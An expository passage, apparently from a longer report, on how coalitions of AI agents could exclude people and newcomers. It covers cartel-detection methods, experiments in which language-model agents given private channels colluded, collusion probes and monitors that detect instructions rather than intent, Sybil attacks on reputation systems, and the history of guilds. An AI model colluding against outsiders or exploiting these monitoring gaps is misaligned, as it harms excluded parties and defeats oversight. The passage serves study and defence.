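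Drexler's conclusion depends on people keeping the systems varied and independent, which takes deliberate design. His argument is also about systems that answer questions, and it is less clear how far it extends to agents that trade, negotiate and build up histories together over months. Agents that start different can also converge on a shared convention, as the letter-naming populations did.

Even if Drexler is right, his argument only rules out a deliberate coalition against people. AI agents could still exclude people without colluding. Twenty agents that belong to twenty rival companies will each drop a human partner whose delay loses them more than 2. Rivalry makes this more likely, since an agent that waits for people loses business to one that doesn't. So the conflicting aims that protect people from a conspiracy among AI systems also add to the pressure on those systems to deal mainly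 with one another, which is the first step in the chain.

### People keep legal control

People could also stop the process by law. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and AI systems can't own property or sign contracts unless the law lets them or their owners do so. On this view, people may become less necessary and even lose some economic power, but their institutions will still respond.

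Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

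People may also react before the harm arrives. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can bring down a sound bank. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off large political conflicts. He calls such a break a "social singularity". That possibility makes a quiet, steady loss of power less likely, but a conflict over AI could also end badly for most people. Jedlička uses his historical examples mainly to suggest patterns, and they can't show how likely resistance is to succeed.

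Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it might fail. Citizens could keep the vote while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them and to draft and interpret their laws. A government with AI surveillance could also spot a protest movement early and stop it. Among rentier states, Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so a government that lives largely on other income can keep answering to its citizens if they secured their rights first. But oil states still need human officials, police and soldiers, so even Norway doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them.

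The law therefore protects people best while governments and employers still need them, and only if people notice the problem in time. Wages and growth could look healthy for years after people had begun to lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking what fraction of large companies' major decisions AI systems make. Voters could use these figures to notice their loss of influence while they could still act.

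## How can a harmful coalition be told from a sound partnership?

A company may buy from the same supplier for years because the supplier is good, so repeat business alone is little evidence of a harmful coalition. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* gives an example from public works in Italy. Officials had to award contracts above a certain value by open auction, but below that value they had some choice over which firms to invite. When they had that choice, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results the study could observe were no worse and may have been better.

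Cartels produce repeat business too. Firms that rig bids often take turns winning, or leave each contract to whoever held it before. But honest firms can show both patterns, as Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*. A builder with a full order book has higher costs, so it bids high and another firm wins. A firm that has done a job before may have learned to do it more cheaply.

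Besides counting who deals with whom, an investigator has to find out whether the arrangement harms outsiders, whether members would accept an equally good outsider, and whether the arrangement would continue after its original reason was gone. Each question needs its own test because the answers can differ.

### Comparing outsiders with a baseline

To measure harm, an investigator compares what outsiders got with what they would have got without the coordination. In the two-seller example, a formula gave the competitive price, so finding the buyers' loss took only subtraction. Real markets have no such formula, so the investigator has to estimate the competitive price.

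One way to detect a harmful coalition is to compare its prices with those in a similar market. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari recount that in the 1980s organised crime ran a club in New York that rigged bids on concrete contracts worth over $2 million. Concrete cost 70% more there than in other American cities. Many things cost more in New York, so the club can't account for the whole difference. If comparable materials cost 20% more there, the fair price of concrete would be 120 for every 100 paid elsewhere, and a price of 170 would be about 42% too high.

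Another way is to compare prices before and after the coordination ends. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that the average price fell by 16% when one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. Both methods can mislead, because the comparison city may have a cartel of its own, or costs may change just as the conspiracy ends.

With AI agents, researchers can rerun the same situation without the coordination. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *COLOSSEUM* with teams of language-model agents that were supposed to maximise a joint score. In one environment, the agents divided up software tickets. The score rose with the number and importance of the tickets they took, and fell when a ticket went to an agent with the wrong skills or when two agents claimed the same one. In the other two environments, agents scheduled meetings or moved patients and supplies through hospitals.

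The team's *regret* is the best possible joint score minus the score the team achieved. Each agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If outsiders average 4 and a coalition's two members average 1, the advantage is 3. If the same two members would have had an advantage of 1 without coordinating, the coordination added 2.

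Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without telling them to collude or hinting at it. They tested 19 models on ten matched set-ups each, with and without the channel. Another model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, which the paper's main text counts as collusion in action. But if increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. It did affect what they said, raising the collusion rating by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. That is still a small change, since under the simplest of the three rating guides, a 2 means coordination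 that could be normal cooperation.

In a longer follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the channel raised the advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because its first result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory. When they told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models.

In the hospital environment, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage when they pursued their own reward, while the team's regret stayed close to normal. An auditor should therefore look beyond the team's overall score, which would not have revealed this advantage.

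The coalition advantage doesn't measure harm directly, because it also rises when members do better and outsiders do no worse. It can also miss a real loss, because each agent's regret is calculated with the other agents' choices held fixed. Suppose two members claim the best tickets and an outsider takes the best one left. The outsider's regret is zero, even though it might have had a better ticket without the coalition. Comparing the outsiders' actual rewards with and without the channel would avoid both problems. Either measure requires the investigator to know who belongs to the coalition, and *COLOSSEUM* also assumes an exact formula for what the group should achieve, but few real markets provide either.

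### Sending in matched newcomers

To test for exclusion, an auditor can offer members two partners who differ only in whether they belong. Suppose the five purchasing agents receive 200 offers from established suppliers and 200 from newcomers, with the same prices, goods and delivery terms. They accept 90% of the established suppliers' offers and 60% of the newcomers'. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

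√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.041

The gap of 0.30 is about seven times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation.

But the buyers may know less about the newcomers, so the auditor repeats the offers and gives both kinds of supplier the same verified record. If the buyers now accept newcomers 90% of the time, missing information caused the gap. If they still accept only 60%, the label caused it. If they accept 80%, missing information explains two-thirds of the gap, and the remaining ten points are still almost three standard errors. With only 50 offers of each kind, those ten points would be less than one and a half standard errors, and the auditor couldn't tell whether any bias remained.

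In this second round, both suppliers should have unfamiliar names, because Chen's experiment with renamed partners showed that agents can recognise old partners even when group labels are hidden. The buyers must also have equal reason to believe both records, or the auditor may mistake doubt about a record for dislike of a newcomer.

The calculation assumes that the 400 decisions are independent, but buyers that share a record may all copy the first decision about a newcomer. If the decisions come in identical batches of ten, 200 offers contain as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error grows to about 0.13, so the gap is a little over two standard errors instead of seven. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test, so the offers should look like ordinary business. The auditor should record the terms as well as the answer, since buyers might accept newcomers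 just as often but pay them less.

An auditor can't always send in newcomers. Kawai and colleagues instead use records of past auctions in which the lowest bid won, looking only at those where the two lowest bids were almost equal. If firms are competing, the winner of such a near-tie is practically random. The previous holder of the contract should then win about half of its near-ties with challengers, even if it usually has lower costs. Winning 70 out of 100 would be four standard errors above half.

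They tried this on auctions for school milk contracts in Ohio, where the authorities had charged several dairies with agreeing not to undercut a district's supplier from the year before. When all the bidders in an auction were implicated, narrow winners were significantly more likely than narrow losers to be the previous supplier. When none were, there was no significant difference, although that sample was more than ten times as large.

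The method doesn't transfer directly to the purchasing agents, because they weigh a supplier's record as well as its price. A regular supplier that wins most near-ties on price may have a better record. Distinguishing favoritism from a preference for better records still requires comparing offers from suppliers with matching records.

### Removing the original reason

An auditor can test for lock-in by removing whatever first justified the arrangement and seeing whether it continues. Suppose the buyers stopped trying new suppliers when vetting one took three weeks. The auditor could cut vetting to an hour and watch where the orders go. If new suppliers start getting orders, the slow vetting was keeping them out. If nothing changes, the buyers may be avoiding new suppliers out of habit, even though the original reason is gone.

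Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran a test of this kind with people acting as competing sellers. Sellers made higher profits when they could talk to each other, and they kept colluding successfully after the researchers disabled communication. So an operator that closes a private channel between two pricing agents can't assume that prices will fall.

To test for lock-in, the auditor must remove the reason for the arrangement, not just the arrangement itself. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents still had a reason to use one, so its return was not evidence of lock-in.

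The test also has to run long enough for buyers to adjust. Suppose the 30-point gap in acceptance shrinks by a tenth every week once vetting is fast. After one week it's 27 points, a change too small to detect with two rounds of 400 offers. After ten weeks it's about 10 points, and the drop is clear. An auditor who stopped after a week could mistake slow learning for lock-in. Other conditions may change in the meantime, so it helps to keep a similar group of buyers under the old rules for comparison.

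Even lasting loyalty may be sound, because the regular supplier may still be the best one. The auditor could find out by repeating the matched offers after the change. To check for lock-in in the strict sense, the auditor could also have one buyer place trial orders with newcomers. If that buyer ends up better off, the others had only failed to explore. If it loses by switching alone, although all five would gain by switching together, they are locked in.

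### Screening prices for cartels

Investigators often begin with a screen rather than an experiment. A screen is a statistical search for patterns that are more common under collusion, the best-known of which is unusually stable prices. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied a conspiracy and found that after it collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, while the standard deviation of prices, which measures how much they vary, rose by more than 200%. The researchers then searched for pockets of unusually stable petrol prices around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

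A common measure for auctions is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Bids of 100, 110, 120 and 130 have a coefficient of about 11%, while bids of 118, 120, 121 and 123 have one below 2%. According to *On suspicious tracks* (2023), which applies screens to railway contracts, several studies have found that the coefficient falls while a cartel is active. One likely reason is that some members bid only for show. Kawai and colleagues describe Porter and Zona's study of road-paving auctions, in which the losing bids of suspected cartel members didn't follow those firms' costs.

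A cartel may include only some of the bidders. If three colluders bid 118, 120 and 122 and two independent firms bid 95 and 140, the coefficient of variation for all five bids is over 13%, which looks normal, but for the colluders' bids alone it's under 2%. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes a method that handles such cases by calculating the measures for every possible group of three or four bids. But five bidders form ten groups of three, and the more groups an investigator checks, the more often honest bids will be close by coincidence.

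*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) used group-based screens and machine learning on data from Italy, Japan and Switzerland. On average, it classified at least nine out of ten groups correctly. Even with that accuracy, most alarms could be false, because most groups of firms in a market are probably honest. Suppose a screen catches 90% of cartels and wrongly flags 10% of honest groups, and one group in twenty is a cartel. Out of 1,000 groups, the screen flags 45 cartels and 95 honest groups, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. A firm under suspicion can face heavy legal consequences.

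Markets can also look collusive for innocent reasons, such as changes in technology or firms leaving the market (Oxera, 2018). Sellers whose AI agents run the same model on the same data might post similar prices without colluding, so investigators would need new baselines for honest pricing. Kawai and colleagues recommend using screens to decide where to investigate, but not as a substitute for direct evidence such as testimony or messages.

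Price screens would also do little to help the new supplier. The buyers' refusal to try it may not make prices steadier, so an investigator who looked only at prices could miss the exclusion.

### What collusion probes detect

Language models offer evidence that human cartels don't, because researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. Earlier tests suggested that probes could identify colluding agents almost perfectly. But Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that probes mostly detect whether an agent has been told to collude.

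In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, a committee of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a target option. Some agents had a secret brief to steer the committee towards the target, and usually a private channel as well. In earlier tests every colluder had such a brief and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting only the brief. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added refusers, which got the same brief and a note that they had declined it. Like the matched newcomers, refusers help to separate two causes that usually occur together, in this case having the brief and deciding to follow it.

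A published type of probe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. Given a random colluder and a random refuser, it scored the colluder higher 46% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

They then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. The probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly until they deleted the brief and the private messages from the model's context. The table shows how often the probe scored a random colluder above a random refuser.

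| Task and model | With the brief | Brief removed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B | 100% | 61% |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 100% | 75% |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 100% | 80% |
| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 100% | 77% |

Most, but not all, of the signal came from the brief. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never been given inputs without a brief for these agents.

Timing can also inflate a monitor's score. A rule that looked for votes for the target was almost perfect after the vote, but before it there were no votes to check. Monitors that read only the public discussion also did badly before the vote, mostly because they lacked evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued for the target in public.

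Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe can read an agent's decision to collude. They gave agents the same brief, let each choose whether to go along, and trained the probe on those choices. The probe still ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time after they removed the brief. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a setting that raised a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions. Its worst false alarms were for agents who were coordinating honestly. It responded more to private agreement than to hidden intent, so even this probe has trouble telling a harmful coalition from a sound partnership.

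Probes may still help when nobody can see an agent's instructions, for example after an intruder has changed them. They also detected a collusive goal that Mohsin and Rahman had trained into a model without mentioning it in any prompt. But at the threshold set in the main experiment, the probe that ranked those agents best raised false alarms in more than a fifth of the honest groups.

The purchasing agents have no secret instructions and no collusive goal, so even a perfect collusion probe could find nothing wrong with them. Mohsin and Rahman also tried their probe on conversations from another study, in which agents had begun to collude openly without being told to, and it did no better than chance. A classifier that only counted words ranked the colluders correctly 89% of the time, because the agents had discussed their collusion in plain language.

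### Who needs to hold the data

Members' own logs are a poor basis for any of these tests. The five buyers record their orders and deliveries, but they may not record the offers they turned down, and they have no way to record what a supplier lost by closing a factory or what a customer overpaid. Members may also alter their records, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

The near-tie method needs losing bids as well as winning ones. Public buyers often have both, and a growing number of countries run automated screens on their bid data. In a private market, the platform that carries the offers could keep the rejected ones. Outsiders would have to supply their own costs and losses, since nobody else has them. Only someone with access to the model's internal activity can run a probe, so most customers of closed commercial models can't.

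The investigator therefore should not be a member, and must be able to combine records from members, outsiders and the platform. The matched-newcomer and persistence tests also require someone with permission to place test offers and to change the rules for some agents but not others.

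## How can a trust system stay open to newcomers without inviting cheats?

The best reason to distrust newcomers is that some of them are past cheats using new names. An online seller that cheats can often change its name, and buyers then can't tell it from an honest beginner. If buyers treated every stranger well, such a seller could keep cheating without losing anything. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party poses as many, or comes back under new names, to gain trust it hasn't earned.

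### When a new name costs nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) shows that when people can easily change names, treating newcomers badly for a while can be the best arrangement available. In its model, a large population meets in random pairs every round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. After each round, some players leave permanently and newcomers replace them. Players occasionally cheat by mistake.

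If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just broken the rules, and almost nobody would cheat on purpose. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can collect the payoff of 2, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by always cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, and cheating an established player raises the cheat's payoff by 1. The cheat has a nine-in-ten chance of still being around for the next round, so starting again as a newcomer must lower its payoff in that round by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to cancel the gain. Established players can bring this about by cheating newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer then averages just under zero in its first round and an established player averages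 1.06, so a player gains nothing by cheating and returning under a new name. The average payoff across all players falls from 1 to about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never disappear, no other equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established players cheat newcomers. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive, and cheating newcomers achieves this with the smallest loss. It lowers the pair's joint payoff by 1 and creates a gap of 3 between the two players' payoffs. If both cheated, their joint payoff would fall by 2 and they would earn the same amount. A gentler rule, under which newcomers are cheated only after a round in which somebody cheated, would rarely spare them, because somebody in a large population makes a mistake in almost every round.

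This argument strongly supports probation, but it does little to justify how the five purchasing agents treat the new supplier. Newcomers in the model go through one round of probation and then belong, and nobody can refuse to deal with them. The new supplier never gets that chance. The buyers could pay a new supplier only after inspecting its delivery, much as eBay sellers in the 1990s waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods. The argument also depends on names being free, and it addresses only honesty, since no player in the model is incompetent.

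### What it costs to try strangers

Suppose a buyer's regular supplier is worth 8 a round. A newcomer is worth 12 a round if it's good and 0 if it's bad, and one trial order reveals which. If 30% of newcomers are good, the buyer tries an average of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, bad ones before finding a good one. In each bad trial, the buyer loses the 8 it would have got from its regular supplier, so the expected loss is 18.7. The good newcomer then brings in 4 more per round than the regular supplier, so the buyer recovers its loss in about five rounds.

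Now let the bad suppliers return under new names. If there are 30 good newcomers and 70 bad ones, each bad one has to come back only about seven times to push the share of good ones down to 5%. The buyer can then expect 19 bad trials and a loss of 152, which takes 38 rounds to recover. The good newcomers are as good as before, but a buyer that needs parts for only another 20 rounds is right to turn them all away. In general, a trial pays only if the share of good newcomers is at least

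2/(*L* + 2)

where *L* is the number of rounds for which the buyer will need a supplier. For 20 rounds that is 9%.

The five buyers could divide the trials among themselves and share the results. Even if only 5% of newcomers were good, each buyer would then lose about 30 and recover it in less than eight rounds, provided the good supplier they found could serve all five. But each buyer would do even better by letting the other four run the trials, so they'd need to agree on whose turn it was.

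### Ways to open the loop

*Set exploration* assigns a fixed share of orders without regard to trust, which weakens the step from trust to more dealings. If the buyer sends one order in twenty to an untried newcomer, it loses 0.22 a round when 30% of newcomers are good and 0.37 when 5% are. A buyer can start this without anyone's permission. However, it also guarantees cheats a steady supply of first orders, and they get nineteen out of every twenty when only 5% of newcomers are good.

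*Fading* makes old successes count for less, which weakens the step from success to trust. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) tested fading in simulations of AgentRank-UC, their algorithm for ranking AI agents. They halved the weight of evidence every 4, 8 or 16 reporting periods. With faster fading, agents dropped sooner when their work got worse and rose sooner when it improved, but the rankings were less stable.

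One suggestion is to halve the weight of past behavior every one to seven days. At seven days, a five-week-old failure counts for 1/32 of a fresh one, so a cheat could wait until its failures barely count. Fading can also make a group more closed, as it did among Skyrms and Pemantle's simulated agents, because the scores of neglected partners fade too. For fading to help outsiders, a neglected partner's score would have to return gradually to a newcomer's starting level, and that level would have to be high enough for some agent to try working with that partner.

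*Records that move between groups* can also spare some newcomers from having to start from nothing. A supplier that the five buyers have never used may have served other companies well for years. Chen's experiments showed that the more capable language models can let such a record outweigh a group label. But the groups have to use the same units and terms in their records. Krishanamachari and Rajesh point out that one agent may log delays in seconds and another in milliseconds, or that "translation" may refer to languages in one place and chemical formulas in another. They propose fixed units, a common list of tasks, signed reports and random audits of 1% to 5% of the relationships in each period. Even with these measures, an undeserved bad mark on a portable record follows a supplier everywhere, and a supplier with no record anywhere gains nothing.

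A *deposit* gives the buyer a reason to deal with a newcomer it doesn't yet trust, which weakens the third step of the loop. If the newcomer put up 8 and forfeited it to the buyer after a bad trial, trials would cost the buyer nothing, however many newcomers were bad. But an honest supplier that fails 20% of the time would lose an average of 1.6 per trial, and somebody would have to judge which deliveries were bad.

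An entry fee doesn't require anyone to judge newcomers, but it burdens the poor more than the rich. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters only a hundredth as much to some rich players as it does to the rest. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and returning under new names. Taking part is worth only 10 in total to a poor player, so any fee that deters the rich keeps out the poor.

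*Verified identity* directly makes it harder for cheats to pose as newcomers. Others can then give an agent some trust before its first dealing, so it no longer needs a success to enter the loop. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person one name per marketplace without learning which name it is. They explain the cryptography with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which lets the applicant prove that this is their only name in that marketplace.

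In their model, this restores almost full cooperation, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust. In practice, a cheat might still borrow other people's identities, and an honest player can't escape an undeserved bad record. One company can also run thousands of AI agents, so the limit would have to apply to the company. Even then, a supplier with a verified identity may be bad at its job.

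### A guaranteed rank isn't a guaranteed order

The remaining option is a minimum rank for everyone. AgentRank-UC builds on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them. It gives each agent *j* a usage score:

usage score of *j* = *d* × (score passed on by the agents that call *j*) + (1 − *d*) × *v*

Here *v* is *j*'s starting share, which doesn't depend on its history, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much history counts. Each agent passes its own score to the agents it calls, in proportion to how often it calls them. A competence score works the same way, except that calls also count for more when they succeed and less when they are slow, expensive or risky. The final rank is the product of the two scores, with an adjustable weight on each.

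The cold-start theorem follows from the last term. Every agent has a positive starting share, so neither score can fall below (1 − *d*) × *v*, and a newcomer that nobody has called still has a rank above zero.

The theorem sets a minimum score for a newcomer, but the amount of business it gets depends on how callers use the scores. With 1,000 agents, equal starting shares and *d* = 0.85, the minimum is 0.15/1,000, or 0.00015. If callers chose at random in proportion to rank, a newcomer with that score might get about one call in 6,700. At that rate, the eighteen trials that the new supplier needed in an earlier example would take around 120,000 calls across the whole market. If callers always chose the top-ranked agent, the newcomer would get no calls.

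In Krishanamachari and Rajesh's simulation, callers consider an agent's popularity and a rough estimate of its competence as well as its rank, and a small constant gives every agent some chance. When they added a good newcomer to a market of 100 agents, it rose gradually if all starting shares were equal, and faster if newcomers started with a slightly larger share. But the callers' estimates gave them some idea that the newcomer was good before anyone had used it, and the five buyers have no such estimates.

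A minimum rank also rewards people who create fake agents. If somebody adds 1,000 fakes to a market of 1,000 real agents, and all starting shares are equal, the fakes hold half of the starting total. That gives them at least 7.5% of the usage score before anyone calls them. They can raise that share by calling one another. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove an upper limit on it, but in this example the limit is 92.5%, which isn't much protection. The competence score helps more, since fakes that do poor work score badly on it. In the simulations, the full ranking gave a colluding group much less weight than usage alone did.

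Krishanamachari and Rajesh would also give larger starting shares to agents that have verified their identity or put down a deposit, and let new names gain influence only gradually. Honest newcomers would then have to pay or wait, much as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

### A newcomer that got in

*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which very many language-model agents compete for tasks. A separate evaluator grades each result from 0 to 10, and an agent's successes and failures feed into its credit score. The formula resembles AgentRank's and includes a minimum, which gives an agent with no history 15 points.

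Nie and colleagues tested whether newcomers could break into a simulated market by adding one excellent agent and one weak one after 500 rounds. The excellent agent's credit climbed quickly, and over the next 500 rounds it received a clearly larger share of the tasks than the other agents. The weak agent's credit soon fell, and it got little work.

This is a good result, but the conditions were easy. Half of the newcomers were good, so by the trial calculation there would be one bad trial on average, and the loss would be recovered in two rounds. The weak agent also couldn't return under another name, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their credit system is still open to Sybil attacks and collusion. They conclude that able newcomers can overtake mediocre incumbents, but the new supplier has a harder task because it is only as good as the supplier it would replace.

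In another simulation by Nie and colleagues, after a long period of competition, excellent agents received 87.5% of the tasks, mediocre ones 9.6% and malicious ones, which did extremely poor work, 2.9%. So one task in eight still went to an agent that the system had good reason to distrust. Nie and colleagues welcome this as room for exploration, but keeping the market open in this way means that some customers get bad work.

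### Cashing in a good name

A newcomer that passes its trials may still cheat later, when there is more to take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital, whose value grows with an agent's ratings and the length of the record behind them, since both bring in business. The agent can go on earning from this capital, or it can give it up by keeping what customers have entrusted to it and starting again under a new name. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it also brings in more business, so there is more to steal.

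Suppose an established agent earns 5 a round and holds 60 of its customers' money. If it takes the money and needs ten rounds to rebuild its business under a new name, it gives up 50 in earnings and comes out 10 ahead. If rebuilding took twenty rounds, it would give up 100 and end up 40 behind. The hardest part of the problem is that when buyers trust newcomers sooner, they help honest new suppliers but also make it more profitable for established agents to cheat and return under new names.

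A deposit of 20, forfeited for cheating, would make honesty the better choice even when rebuilding takes only ten rounds, but honest agents would have to tie up the same amount. Gatta and colleagues study how deposits reduce the temptation to cheat but make honest work more expensive, and can also change how much effort an honest agent puts in. They see the problem as clearest on blockchains, where a standard such as ERC-8004 can give an agent a valuable public record while a replacement identity remains cheap.

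### Making fake customers pay

For very small purchases, outside checks can cost more than the money they protect. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for an online service as part of requesting it. The median payment was one cent, while a service that holds the money until an evaluator approves the work may require a minimum of a dollar. Few customers leave ratings voluntarily. Rankings based on the number of sales are easy to fake, because a seller can create false customers to buy from it and lose only the transaction fees.

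Ramji and colleagues therefore start from the buyer's own past payments. Suppose the buyer already pays provider P. Other customers of P may also pay provider Q, which the buyer has never used, and each of them counts as evidence for Q. How much each customer counts is limited by the amounts it has paid to both providers. A cheat that owns Q can invent customers, but they have to spend real money at P before they count, and the cheat doesn't get that money back. If it spends *m* dollars at the buyer's known providers, its score can't exceed *m*, however many customers it invents.

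The researchers tested this on 813 buyers that later paid a provider they hadn't used before. The best version of the method ranked that provider first for 22.8% of the buyers, compared with 23.2% for a standard recommendation method that counts shared customers. But to reach first place for all 813 buyers, a cheat would have to spend $8,259 under the new method, which is 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and only $358 under the standard one. Reaching first place with just the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost about $291.

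Honest newcomers gain nothing from this method at first, because a provider has no score until someone who shares a provider with the buyer has paid it. The test included only providers with at least two customers. The method makes fakes expensive by ignoring everyone without real customers, including the five buyers' new supplier. It could still work well alongside set exploration. If one of the five placed a trial order, the other four could count that payment as evidence, because they already use the same suppliers.

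The guarantee also requires that the cheat control none of the providers the buyer already pays. This assumption is reasonable for an attack from outside, but it excludes any harm done by the members.

### When the newcomer joins the cartel

Open entry can let in a good supplier without helping the buyers whom members overcharge. In the earlier example, two colluding sellers held the price at 55. If a third seller enters and all three compete, the price falls to 32.5 and each earns about 506. But if the third seller joins the collusion and the three split the same 45 units, each earns 675 and buyers still pay 55. Collusion among three sellers requires only slightly more patience than collusion between two, with a discount factor of at least 0.57 instead of 0.53.

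Enough newcomers may break the agreement. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices came close to the competitive level with five patient sellers but not with three. An auditor who saw the third seller winning orders could correctly report that the market was open, even though buyers were losing as much as before.

None of the other measures would catch these sellers either. They deliver on time, so their records are good and they never forfeit a deposit. Their identities and customers are genuine. When the five companies pass the surcharge on, the people who end up paying it have no entry in the shared record, and a rule about which suppliers may join doesn't lower their bills.

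## Which outside rules break up coalitions that harm others?

Outside rules have broken up some harmful human coalitions by taking away their official protection, rewarding the first member to confess, or making members pay for the harm they caused. These rules work less well when AI agents coordinate without an agreement, and few would help a newcomer that a group merely ignores.

### Guilds and the rulers who protected them

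Guilds controlled many crafts and trades in Europe from the Middle Ages to the Industrial Revolution. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie draws on 17,384 observations of guilds from 23 societies over nine centuries. She describes the typical guild as a club of employers. Its members, called masters, kept prices high and wages low, and their processions and social events strengthened the bonds between them.

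Anyone who wanted to practise a trade had to join its guild, and most people couldn't. Entry fees averaged more than a year's income. Nearly all guilds excluded women, Jews and Muslims, and some in Spain turned away boys whose skin was darker than quince jam. Guilds also exploited outsiders by overcharging customers and underpaying hired workers.

Many guild masters would have hired women and Jews, and customers would have bought from them, so guilds made rules against both the hiring and the buying. The five purchasing agents need no such rule, because none of them would try the new supplier anyway. Guilds needed rulers to enforce their rules, and in return gave the rulers cash, taxes, favourable loans and political support. Ogilvie argues that guilds lasted because this exchange enriched both sides at everyone else's expense.

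After 1500, rulers in France, Spain, Austria and the German territories enforced guild privileges more strictly, while governments in England, Flanders and the Netherlands gradually moved away from them. Ogilvie lists several probable reasons for this shift away from privileges. Parliaments limited how rulers could raise money and reward special interests, towns competed with one another, and better tax collection made rulers less tempted to sell privileges. Prosperous people outside the guilds also objected. She adds that the underlying causes need much more research.

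Her account suggests that changing the protector's incentives may be easier than changing the members'. For AI agents, the protector could be an online marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale and so earns more when its sellers overcharge.

### When a closed group makes trade possible

Avner Greif, another economic historian, studied a closed group that may have done more good. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he describes the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant had to entrust goods to agents abroad who could steal them, and courts were little help over such distances. Greif argues that the traders shared news about their agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

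His theory also explains why members hired one another. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10. A member who expects ten more jobs if he stays honest has no reason to steal as long as each job pays at least 1 more than his next-best work. An outsider who expects only two more jobs would need each to pay at least 5 more than his next-best work. Members are therefore cheaper to hire, even if outsiders are no less honest by nature. Since every merchant makes the same calculation, outsiders are right to expect few jobs, and the exclusion lasts without a ruler to enforce it.

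Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast (1994) argued similarly that medieval merchant guilds could protect traders abroad by boycotting a city that mistreated them. Jeremy Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) rejected Greif's account of the Maghribis, arguing that the traders used courts and that their letters contain little evidence of a group-wide boycott. Greif has defended his reading.

The dispute affects what an outside authority should do. If a group profits from privileges, as Ogilvie says the guilds did, breaking it up opens the trade to others. If the group makes trade possible where contracts couldn't otherwise be enforced, breaking it up too early may leave outsiders with no trade to join. Both accounts could be right about different groups, because craftsmen selling in their own town needed private enforcement less than merchants shipping goods overseas. AI agents that can use deposits,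 verified identities and ordinary courts have less justification for keeping their group closed than the Maghribis did.

### Why the first cartel member confesses

Members of a secret cartel have to trust one another not to report it. Leniency programmes exploit this by waiving the fine for the first firm to confess, while the others pay full or reduced fines.

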